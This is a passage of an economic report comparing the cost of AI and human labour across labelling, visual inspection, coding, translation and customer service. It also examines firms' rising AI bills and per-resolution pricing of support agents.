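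*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people with GPT-5.2 at finding hate speech in TikTok comments. The human labels cost 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or 0.11 cents each, so the ratio of AI to human cost was 0.013. Human prices were similar in all three years (11 cents in 2021, about 9 in 2023 and 8.3 in 2026), so the change in the ratio came almost entirely from AI prices, although the tasks were different.

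By 2026, the choice of model affected the cost of AI labelling more than the three years since 2023 had. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, at a cost of $0.04 to $7.90 per 1,000 items. If a human label costs 8.3 cents, the ratios range from 0.0005 to 0.095. Gilardi and colleagues paid just under $3 per 1,000 for ChatGPT in 2023, so some buyers in 2026 were paying more per label.

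The most expensive models can cost about two-thirds as much as people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a crowd-work price of £0.41, or about 55 cents, for an example labelled by three people. It estimates that labelling the same example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model run on the researchers' own computers (a ratio of 0.005) and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro (a ratio of 0.66). Both AI estimates assume about 10,000 tokens per example. The first uses a running cost from another paper, and the second uses OpenAI's list prices.

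The ratio also depends on how researchers run the job. Gilardi and colleagues sent ChatGPT one text at a time, so they paid for the instructions again with every text. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reuses their data and argues for sending texts in batches. An 80% saving would have lowered the 2023 ratio to about 0.007. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that all crowd workers had to be paid, although only some of their answers were usable. This raised the human cost per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, which would cut any AI-to-human cost ratio by more than half.

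The cost of checking AI output can outweigh these changes. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), online models labelled 64 stories for less than one yuan (about 14 US cents). People then verified the labels, and the whole job took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69 without AI. At equal hourly pay, the ratio was therefore about 0.35, and it would have been about the same if the AI had been free.

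### Visual inspection and the 23% figure

The most quoted result for visual work is a share of wages rather than a cost ratio. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which visual tasks US companies would save money by automating. They identified 420 visual tasks, including inspecting products and reading medical scans, and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would need to be. They then estimated what each company would pay to build and run such a system over five years, and compared this with the cost of the workers' time. Automation would save money on work that accounts for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks.

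The reason is the fixed cost of each system, which Svanberg and colleagues assumed to be $1,765,000 for engineering plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each, and about 6% of their work is checking ingredients. A camera system that did this checking would save about $14,000 a year. At the paper's 5% discount rate, five years of savings are worth about $65,000 today, but the system costs about $2.9 million to build and maintain. About 44 such bakeries would have to share one system to break even, not counting the cost of data or computing.

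The paper's upper estimate for running the system is 40 cents of computing per hour of human work replaced. A baker on $48,000 a year earns about $24 an hour, so the ratio for running costs alone was already about 0.017.

TIME pointed out that the research behind the 23% figure covered only computer vision, not more flexible models such as GPT-4, but people often quote the figure as if it applied to AI in general. For example, MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024), from the university where several of the researchers worked, presented it as a forecast that AI would displace only a quarter of potential tasks and jobs in the near term.

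A company that rents a general model doesn't pay $1,765,000 to build its own. The provider spreads that cost over all its customers, who pay by the token. The paper's closest case to renting is a "bare-bones" system with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which raises the share worth automating from 23% to 49%. In that case, each company still spends at least $165,000 on every task it automates. A bakery that sends photos to a general model may not need an engineering team.

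Part of the argument still applies to general models, because someone has to install the camera, test the model on real ingredients and decide what happens when its output is uncertain. If that work costs the bakery more than $14,000 a year, the bakers should keep checking the ingredients themselves, even if the model is free.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that allows for partial automation, estimates that companies acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate visual tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for such work. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy. The two papers use different models, so the difference between 23% and 11% does not show a change over time. Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once they include language models.

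A more recent example of visual work does use general models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that labeling a short video with a commercial model costs 0.34 to 0.51 times as much as with a person, and 0.068 times as much with a model run on the company's own computers. People still handle some videos, but human labor fell by 27%, 52% and 85% for three kinds of content problem.

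The total saving with the company's own models is 25% to 79%, according to the paper. Those figures match a calculation that includes the AI's cost only for the videos it takes over from people. If a commercial model had to look at every video first, at 34% of the human price, and removed only 27% of the human work, the total cost would be 7% higher than using people alone.

### Programming, documents, translation and questions

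In programming, the length of the tasks AI can do has changed more than the ratio. Most of METR's successful runs in early 2025 had ratios below 0.1. In the later reanalysis, recent models had ratios of about 0.03, although the hardest tasks they could do had grown from minutes to hours. The 90-minute software example had a ratio of 0.009 at late 2026 prices.

The cost of using AI for the same task can fall quickly, as in this example from document review. In an August 2026 blog post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, the software company CatalystNeuro describes using a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and decide whether each had reused certain data. The job cost a little over $100, while work of the same quality would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices. If a professional paid $72.99 an hour needed ten minutes per paper, the human cost would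 be about $122,000, and the ratio of AI cost to human cost would have fallen from roughly 0.03 to 0.001 in five months.

Searching an archive of contracts for one clause is a similar job, but missing the clause can cost far more than reading the contracts. A law firm would probably have a person check at least some of the results, and that person's time would then make up most of the cost.

AI translation is also cheap before the cost of checking is included. A 1,000-word text is about 1,300 tokens and its translation is at least as long, so translating it with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about three cents. A human translator at an assumed ten cents a word would cost $100, for a ratio of 0.0003. If the buyer also paid an editor a third of the translator's price to revise the AI translation, the ratio would be 0.33.

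*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives prices for answering factual questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. If an expert paid $72.99 an hour needed half an hour per question, the ratio of AI cost to human wages fell from 0.008 to 0.00001.

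| Work | Date | AI cost | Human cost | Cost ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling text, people redo uncertain labels | 2021 | – | 11 cents per 50 tokens | 0.04–0.50 | Inferred from prices |
| Labelling tweets and news | 2023 | Under 0.3 cents | About 9 cents | 0.03 | Measured |
| Labelling TikTok comments | 2026 | 0.11 cents | 8.3 cents | 0.013 | Measured |
| Visual checks, running cost only | 2023 prices | 40 cents an hour | $24 an hour | 0.017 | Inferred from prices |
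| Labelling short videos | 2026 | – | – | 0.068–0.51 | Reported in relative units |
| Programming, successful runs | Early 2025 | – | $143.61 an hour | Mostly under 0.1 | Measured runs |
| Programming, successful runs | 2026 analysis | – | $143.61 an hour | 0.03 | Measured token use, estimated prices |
| Screening 10,000 papers | March 2026 | Several thousand dollars | $122,000 | About 0.03 | Inferred, human time assumed |
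| Screening 10,000 papers | August 2026 | Just over $100 | $122,000 | 0.001 | Inferred, human time assumed |
| Translating 1,000 words | Late 2026 | 3 cents | $100 | 0.0003 | Inferred, human price assumed |
| Answering a science question | January 2025 | 30 cents | $36.50 | 0.008 | Estimated AI cost, human time assumed |
| Answering a science question | Mid-2026 | 0.04 cents | $36.50 | 0.00001 | Estimated AI cost, human time assumed |

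None of the ratios for documents, translation or questions includes checking.

### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The science exam is one of five benchmarks that Roodman (2026) used in *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, to estimate how quickly the cost of AI falls in general. The others test mathematics, science or games of skill such as chess. Roodman tracked the lowest cost at which any model could reach each score. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) is left after a year, a 13-fold fall.

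The rate of decline varies by subject and slows with time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Epoch AI earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on a set of very hard mathematics problems barely moved for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

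Wage growth adds very little to this. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year and wages rise by a fraction *g*, then after *n* years:

cost ratio = starting ratio / (13 × (1 + *g*))^*n*

Suppose AI and a person cost the same today and wages rise 3% a year. The ratio of AI cost to wages would be 0.075 after one year and 0.0056 after two. If wages stayed flat, it would be 0.077 after one year and 0.0059 after two.

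But the cost of checking rises with wages. In the 90-minute software example, 15 minutes of checking by a developer brought the ratio to 0.18. If the price of AI fell 13-fold in a year and wages rose 3%, the ratio would be 0.17. It can't fall below that unless the checking gets faster, because 15 minutes is a sixth of 90.

### Why recorded ratios fall more slowly

The 13-fold yearly fall found on science and mathematics exams probably doesn't apply to text labelling. At that rate, the 2023 labelling ratio would have fallen to about 0.000015 by 2026, but GPT-5.2's measured ratio was almost a thousand times higher. Researchers in 2026 used a much stronger model than the ChatGPT of 2023, and they paid for the extra ability whether or not the task needed it. Even the cheapest language model in the September 2026 tests was only about 75 times cheaper per label than ChatGPT had been.

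*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models and estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). But the average price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year. New models were better than old ones and cost about as much, while models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper each year.

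A buyer who stays with the same model therefore gets almost none of the saving, while a buyer who always switches to the newest model gets better work at a similar price. The ratio falls fastest for a buyer who needs the same task done and keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do it.

Zhu's estimate that prices fall 40% a year is a far slower decline than Epoch AI's 13-fold a year, partly because Zhu measures the average price of tokens across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the price of a finished answer from the cheapest model. A new model that needs fewer tokens lowers the price of an answer but not the price of a token. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task and could not establish a decline, but says the data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

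Harder work also needs more tokens, and sometimes more expensive ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering used many more tokens per task and cost 10 to 80 times as much per token as other models. That premium disappeared within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

A stronger model can save money even when each attempt costs more. In GDPval, an attempt by GPT-5 cost about ten times as much as one by GPT-4o, but an acceptable result cost about a third as much once checking and retries were included.

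## Why do some companies spend more on AI than on salaries?

AI usually costs less per task than a person, but a company can spend more on AI than on salaries if it runs far more tasks than it would hire people to do. Some of the most quoted AI bills also include computing unrelated to replacing employees.

### The cases reported in 2026

In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". In *AI can cost more than human workers now*, Axios interpreted the remark as a sign that human labor might be more cost-efficient than AI.

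Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026). It was therefore spending at three times the planned rate. Uber planned badly, but this doesn't show that AI cost more than its engineers. By June, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), it had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, so someone who uses two can spend $3,000.

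A Goldman Sachs research note from the same spring found that some software companies were spending the equivalent of roughly 10% of their engineering labor costs on AI, according to Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again*. The note also found that companies were exceeding their first budgets for running models "by orders of magnitude".

The highest figures come from OpenAI. By mid-August, its median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). The average must be at least $940 a day, because a tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 and the next 40% used at least $600. In November, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

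The table compares these amounts with the cost of a median US software developer, about $196,000 a year with benefits.

| Case | AI spending | Equivalent number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Uber employee at the limit for one tool | $1,500 a month | 0.09 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August | $600 a day | 0.8 |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile, August | $7,000 a day | 9 |
| Top OpenAI researchers, November | Up to $23,000 a day | Up to 31 |

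OpenAI's August figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, but running its own models presumably costs the company less. Its researchers also don't pay for what they use, so they have less reason to economize than customers do.

AI use at OpenAI has grown very fast. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports the same pace, based on Epoch AI's analysis of the data. Monthly doubling can't last long, since it would multiply spending by 4,096 in a year.

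### Total spending and cost per task

None of these figures is a cost ratio, because a company's bill also depends on how many tasks it runs:

AI bill / payroll = cost ratio × (tasks run by AI / tasks done by people)

A company can spend more on AI than on salaries, even if agents cost less per task, when it runs them on many more tasks than its staff complete. Suppose ten people cost a company $2 million a year and complete 2,000 tasks, or $1,000 per task. An agent does a similar task for $50, a cost ratio of 0.05. If the company runs agents on 60,000 tasks, thirty times as many as its staff complete, it pays $3 million, or 1.5 times its payroll. At this cost ratio, the AI bill exceeds the payroll once agents run more than 20 times as many tasks as people.

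The company's gain is the value of the 60,000 tasks, minus the $3 million it spent and the cost of checking them. It did not save $57 million, even though people would have charged $60 million for the same work, because it would never have hired 300 people to do it.

Checking also limits how much of this work the staff can use. If checking a task takes 5% of the time a person would need to do it, checking all 60,000 tasks would take 15 people, and the company has only ten.

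AI bills can rise while prices fall if usage grows fast enough. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times the tokens at half the price means spending 2.75 times as much. Bain attributes this to companies moving to better models instead of keeping the savings, and then giving those models bigger jobs.

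### What else is in the bill?

Catanzaro's team develops AI, so it needs computing to train and test models whether or not it uses agents. His remark doesn't separate that computing from the cost of agents that write code or do other staff work. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier, keeping eight processors busy for a year costs about $210,000, more than a median developer costs. Computing for a researcher who used that much would cost more than employing the researcher, even without any AI assistance. Nvidia could not avoid this cost by hiring more people, because they would need processors too. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to replace an employee with AI.

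Other bills do consist mostly of agents, often many at once. In August, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A more extreme example is Peter Steinberger, the creator of the OpenClaw agent. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, running 100 agents nonstop for 30 days on a large codebase costs $300,000 to $1.3 million, depending on their speed. That is as much as 18 to 80 median developers. But it comes to only $4 to $18 for each hour that an agent runs, compared with $94 for an hour of a developer's time. (An hour of running isn't an hour-equivalent, so these rates don't show which is cheaper for the same work.)

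Repeated attempts add to the bill without adding finished work. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said in September that the same task can cost up to 30 times more in one run than in another (Estrada, 2026, *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*). He attributed much of the cost to reasoning and repeated refinement before the final output. Bai and colleagues measured the same 30-fold spread on software faults. If the agents in the example above needed four runs for each finished task, the $3 million would buy 15,000 tasks at $200 each, and the cost ratio would be 0.2 instead of 0.05.

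Some employers also rewarded heavy use. Uber ranked its teams on an internal leaderboard by how much AI they used, and Meta had leaderboards for individual employees. Meta's staff reportedly used 60 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, and Fortune calculated, according to Tech Brew, that the top-ranked person could have spent over $1 million in that month. Employees can climb such a ranking by using more tokens, even on work that nobody needs.

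Finally, agents do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike describes a startup whose agents automatically fixed style errors, merge conflicts and outdated dependencies. Pike also began reporting bugs and suggesting improvements that the team would not have had time for before. The bill reached $10,000 a week, as much as 2.7 median developers would cost. Epoch AI argues that without AI, OpenAI's engineers would build less or build differently, so an estimate of how long people would have needed to write the same code is only an upper bound on the time saved.

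### How much should a software team spend on agents?

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Herbold (2026) tested this kind of spending target with a simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, published in October.

The simulation follows a software project week by week for two years. Feature requests arrive at random. Developers and agents build the features, and both introduce bugs. Agents can fill eight roles, such as writing features, reviewing code and looking for security flaws. Each bug left in a release costs the company money. A search program tries thousands of teams and picks the one with the lowest cost per feature, counting salaries, tokens and released bugs. Herbold ran the search for 432 combinations of assumptions about the developers, the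 project, the agents and the cost of bugs.

Developers cost more than agents in 65% of the cheapest teams. The median team spent 32 cents on agents for every dollar it spent on developers, somewhat less than Huang's 50 cents, but the best amount varied widely. When a project needed features extremely quickly, the best amount to spend on agents was sometimes over 100 times what the team spent on developers.

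The 32 cents is far more than the simulation's cost per feature would suggest. At its middle settings, an agent builds a feature for $3.80, while a developer who costs $150,000 a year takes two hours, which costs $144. The agent therefore costs 2.6 cents for each dollar the developer costs. The agents' bill is so much larger partly because 61% of it pays for finding bugs. A bug can cost far more than a feature, and in the model a major bug that reaches users costs at least $25,000.

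Human supervision limits how many agents a team can use. Herbold assumes that a developer spends 2.5 hours a week monitoring each supervised agent, so 16 agents fill a 40-hour week. Good documentation makes monitoring quicker and can raise the limit to 27. At either limit, the developer has no time left to write code, fix bugs or approve designs.

The practical limit can be much lower, because agents also hand back work they can't finish. At the middle settings, an agent that builds features all week handles 178 and passes about 2% of them to a developer, who needs two hours for each, or about seven hours in total. With monitoring included, supervising four agents working at full speed would take up one developer's week. Agents that only review code need no supervision in the model, so a company can add more of them without hiring anyone.

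The 2.5 hours is an assumption based on early evidence that developers rarely interrupt their agents. A company that needed five hours per agent would reach the limit at eight agents instead of 16. Herbold took most of the other settings from benchmarks and published estimates and has not yet compared the results with real projects.

Teams with agents were cheaper than people alone in 71.6% of the scenarios that people alone could handle. This rose to 98.8% with the most capable agents and fell to 44.4% with weak, expensive ones. AI spending relative to pay was also highest with the weak, expensive agents. Herbold concludes that high token use is a poor sign of productivity, and recommends measuring the total cost per feature, including bugs.

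### Waste or worthwhile extra output?

The evidence for waste is strongest at Uber. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to link the company's rising use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers. He said more work might be getting finished, but he could not point to 25% more useful features. Because Uber rewarded use of the tools, that use is weak evidence that employees found them worth the price. Pike also decided that $10,000 a week was too much, even though the team was moving faster.

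The economist Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, sees the rising bills as a normal response to lower prices. He compares AI to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because they found more uses for it. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models doubled in roughly the first half of 2026, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. The increase is consistent with Slok's explanation, but it could also reflect widespread waste, because spending data don't show what the tokens produced.

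Evidence about output is more useful, and OpenAI has published some. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. In the November figures that Udinmwen reports, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI also had more computing power for experiments than in 2025, and it expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

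The more a company spends on AI, the more extra work it needs in return to break even. If a developer's work is worth what the developer costs, an Uber employee who spends the full $18,000 a year on one tool has to produce only about 9% more useful work to cover the bill. A company at Goldman Sachs's 10% needs about 10% more. These gains are small, so AI spending at ordinary software companies could easily be worthwhile, though Macdonald's comments suggest that a company may struggle to confirm even gains this small. But someone who uses $23,000 of AI a day has to produce extra work worth as much as that of about 30 developers.

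Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on the value of each task. If Pike's colleague made the reported 30 code changes a day for a five-day week, $10,000 would buy 150 changes at about $67 each, which is what 43 minutes of a developer's time costs. That is a lot to pay for correcting a style error, but little for fixing a customer's problem the same day.

Hämäläinen suggests judging agents by what a task costs, how often they succeed and how long a person needs to verify the work. These are the main inputs to the earlier break-even formula, and a leaderboard that counts tokens measures none of them.

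## What do customers pay when AI agents are sold by the finished job?

In customer service, published prices run from $0.50 to $2 for each request that an AI agent closes without a human. A person handling the same request usually costs several times as much. The buyer's total costs fall by a smaller proportion, though, because people still handle the requests that the AI can't, and those tend to be harder.

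Sellers call a closed request a *resolution*, and each seller defines it differently in its contract. Charging for results instead of tokens or user licenses is called *outcome-based pricing*. The payments company Stripe, which worked with the software company Intercom on pricing Intercom's Fin agent, says a seller that charged per user would earn less as its agent improved, because a customer with 1,000 service staff might eventually need only 200.

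In a survey of companies building AI products, 23% charged by the finished job, up from 18% six months earlier (cited in Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*).

### Prices and definitions

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per resolution. Intercom renamed itself after the agent, and Salesforce bought the company for $3.6 billion in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists the company's own Help Agent at $2 per resolution. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation.

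AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists Zendesk's agent at $1.50 per resolution, but Zendesk negotiates its contracts privately. The startup Sierra also charges per resolution, according to *Agentforce Help Agent*, but it doesn't publish a standard price.

The definitions of a finished job come from the sellers. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives Fin's definition, and HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* and Zendesk's help pages give those companies' own. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* takes Salesforce's definition from Prasad Raje, the executive in charge of the product.

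| Agent | Price | What counts as a resolution | If the customer leaves silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent shares a source or takes an action, and the customer doesn't ask for a human within 72 hours | Buyer pays |
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms the answer or asks for no more help | Buyer pays, if Fin gave an answer |
| Zendesk | $1.50 (listed) | The customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours, and a language model judges the request resolved | Buyer pays only if the model agrees |
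| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | At least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback, and either no transfer to a human or explicitly positive feedback | Buyer pays, after two turns |

### When the customer gives up

A customer who gave up can leave the same transcript as one who got what they needed, and Fin charges for both. It doesn't charge if it detects frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help.

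When Salesforce launched the Help Agent, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the definition Raje gave Martin, the promise covers only customers who express unhappiness or ask for a person. If someone exchanges two turns of messages and closes the tab, Salesforce bills $2 after two hours (ten minutes for phone calls). When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce cannot know why they left.

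HubSpot settles the question after 72 hours, and negative feedback after that doesn't change it.

Zendesk's definition is stricter. A model checks the conversation after 72 hours, and if it doesn't confirm that the agent resolved the request, Zendesk labels the conversation "contained" and doesn't charge for it. This should remove many false resolutions, but the seller runs the model, and the model checks only the text, so it can't verify that a promised refund arrived.

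Zendesk's customers had complained about this for years. In a thread under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer with 14 service staff reported in May 2024 that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. The bot hadn't changed, but the customer expected to pay over $10,000 a year more for it.

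An AI agent's reported success rate can also be higher than the share of conversations the customer pays for. Since May 2026, Zendesk's automation rate has included contained conversations, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If an agent has 50 verified and 15 contained resolutions in 100 conversations, this change raises its rate from 50% to 65%, although the service is the same and the customer still pays for only the 50 verified resolutions.

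Buyers can also pay for both the AI and a person on the same request. In March 2026, Intercom began billing for "outcomes", which include planned handoffs. If a company has told Fin, Intercom's AI agent, to collect a customer's details and pass the case to staff, it pays $0.99 for Fin's part as well as the staff's wages. With HubSpot, a conversation can still count as resolved if an employee steps in without the customer asking for a human.

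In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research predicts haggling over such definitions. When a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce can supply transcripts to show that it applied the contract's rules correctly, but that doesn't prove the customer's problem was solved.

### The saving on 100 contacts

Few independent figures exist for the cost of a customer contact handled by a person. The research firm Gartner put the average contact by phone, chat or email at $8.01 in 2019. *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, by the investment research company Sacra, gives a rough figure of $10 to $15 per resolution.

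The median US customer service representative earned $20.59 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding benefits at the private-industry average brings this to about $29, so a 12-minute contact costs about $6, before counting supervisors, software and time spent waiting for the next customer. The published AI prices per resolution are 8% to 33% of that $6.

Suppose a company pays people $6 each to handle 100 contacts, for a total of $600. It then buys an AI agent that resolves 60 of them at $1 each, while people handle the other 40, so the total falls to $60 + $240 = $300. The agent costs a sixth as much per resolution, but the company's total cost falls by only half.

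If *s* is the share of contacts the AI resolves, *F* the fee per resolution and *H* the cost of a human-handled contact:

cost per contact = *sF* + (1 − *s*)*H*

This is simpler than the earlier formula for failures redone by hand, because the buyer pays nothing for failed attempts and, in this example, doesn't check the successful ones.

The calculation assumes that every contact costs the same for a person to handle. In practice the AI mostly resolves the easy ones, such as questions about opening hours or the status of an order. Suppose those 60 had cost $4 each and the other 40 had cost $9 each, which still makes $600. The 40 contacts left for people cost $360, or 60% of the original human cost. Adding $60 for the AI brings the total to $420, a saving of 30%.

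| Case | AI fees | People | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People handle everything | $0 | $600 | $600 | – |
| AI resolves 60, all contacts equally hard | $60 | $240 | $300 | 50% |
| AI resolves the 60 easy ones | $60 | $360 | $420 | 30% |
| Same, with a free AI | $0 | $360 | $360 | 40% |
| Same, at $2 per resolution | $120 | $360 | $480 | 20% |
| Same, at $1, but 10 customers come back and need a person at $6 each | $60 | $420 | $480 | 20% |

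Ten false resolutions therefore cost this company as much as doubling the AI's price. Refunding the $1 fee would recover only a sixth of each one's cost. Customers who give up without coming back look like a saving in the service budget, and any lost sales are recorded elsewhere.

A company that also checks the AI's work pays more. Fin's quality-control add-on costs $99 to analyze 1,000 conversations, or about 10 cents each. If Fin resolves 60% of them, the add-on raises the cost of each resolution by about 17 cents, not counting staff time to read the results.

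### Why the price isn't the cost of running the AI

Outcome-based pricing moves the risk of failure to the seller. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, a support conversation that uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 10 cents without caching. If 60% of conversations succeed, the seller's token cost per resolution is 17 cents. If only 30% succeed, it is 33 cents, but the buyer still pays the same fee per resolution.

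Seventeen cents is about a sixth of Fin's price and a twelfth of Salesforce's. That estimate relies on assumed token counts, and the seller also pays for software, sales and support. But a $2 fee clearly isn't evidence that the AI costs $2 to run.

A seller's cost per job can fall much further than its price, as Intercom's Fin shows. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, planning to lose 22 cents each time. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, has since said that Fin reached the gross margins of ordinary software. If that means the 70–80% common among software companies, a resolution now costs Fin about 20 to 30 cents, a fall of roughly three quarters or more that the price alone would not reveal.

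Sellers often base these prices on human pay. When Salesforce introduced a charge of $0.10 per action, it compared its pricing to paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbor's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn. In TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, Zendesk's president of product, Shashi Upadhyay, recommends thinking of agents as "a unit of labor". A price based on what the buyer would otherwise pay a person reflects the buyer's willingness to pay, so it needn't fall when tokens get cheaper.

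Salesforce now owns two agents sold by the resolution, Fin and the Help Agent, and one costs about twice as much as the other. Before the purchase, Salesforce executives described Fin as a way to reach small businesses, while the company aimed the Help Agent at larger ones. The products and their definitions of a resolution differ, but the cost of running them probably doesn't explain the whole price gap.

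Competition can still push prices down. HubSpot went from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolution. At the 65% resolution rate it reported, the old price came to $1.54 per resolution, so the new price is about two thirds lower.

Under some contracts, the buyer still bears part of the risk that the agent will resolve few requests. *Agentforce Help Agent* reports that Salesforce also offers unlimited resolutions for a fee per login or per member. A buyer on those terms pays the same however many requests the agent resolves.

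### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of AI in customer service. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to improve profits by $40 million that year.

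These figures suggest that the conversations were cheap to handle. At 160 hours a month, 700 people work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna had said that customers previously took 11 minutes to resolve an issue, so either the assistant took mostly short requests or the human staff had been handling several chats at once. If the first month's volume continued all year, the $40 million comes to about $1.45 per conversation, far less than the $6 in the example above. An outside agent priced at $2 per resolution might therefore have saved Klarna nothing, and it might also save nothing for companies that use low-wage offshore call centers.

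In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant and expanded its use, although many accounts treated the change as the failure of the experiment. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

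Klarna's figures don't include the cost of running the assistant, so they don't give a cost ratio. The 853 figure is Klarna's own estimate of how many people it would otherwise need, not a count of jobs it cut. Klarna's return to hiring fits the mixed case well, since an AI can handle most contacts and still leave work that customers want a person to do.

### Agents priced like employees

A seller can also charge for an agent by the month, as if it were an employee. In March 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed three monthly prices with investors: $2,000 for an agent for well-paid knowledge workers, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does PhD-level research.

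The middle price comes to $120,000 a year, compared with about $196,000 for a median US developer, including benefits. The cost ratio would be 0.61 if the agent did everything the developer does. If it did half the job, the company would pay $120,000 for work worth $98,000. A monthly price leaves this risk with the buyer, who pays whether or not the agent finishes anything.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 as part of its ordinary subscriptions, which started at $20 a month, and it sells its models to developers by the token. By August 2026, it had also begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

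Heavy use still led to bills the size of salaries. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 worth of AI a day, or about $12,600 over 21 working days, which is more than the reported price of the developer agent. But a customer can reduce that kind of bill by running fewer agents or switching to a cheaper model.

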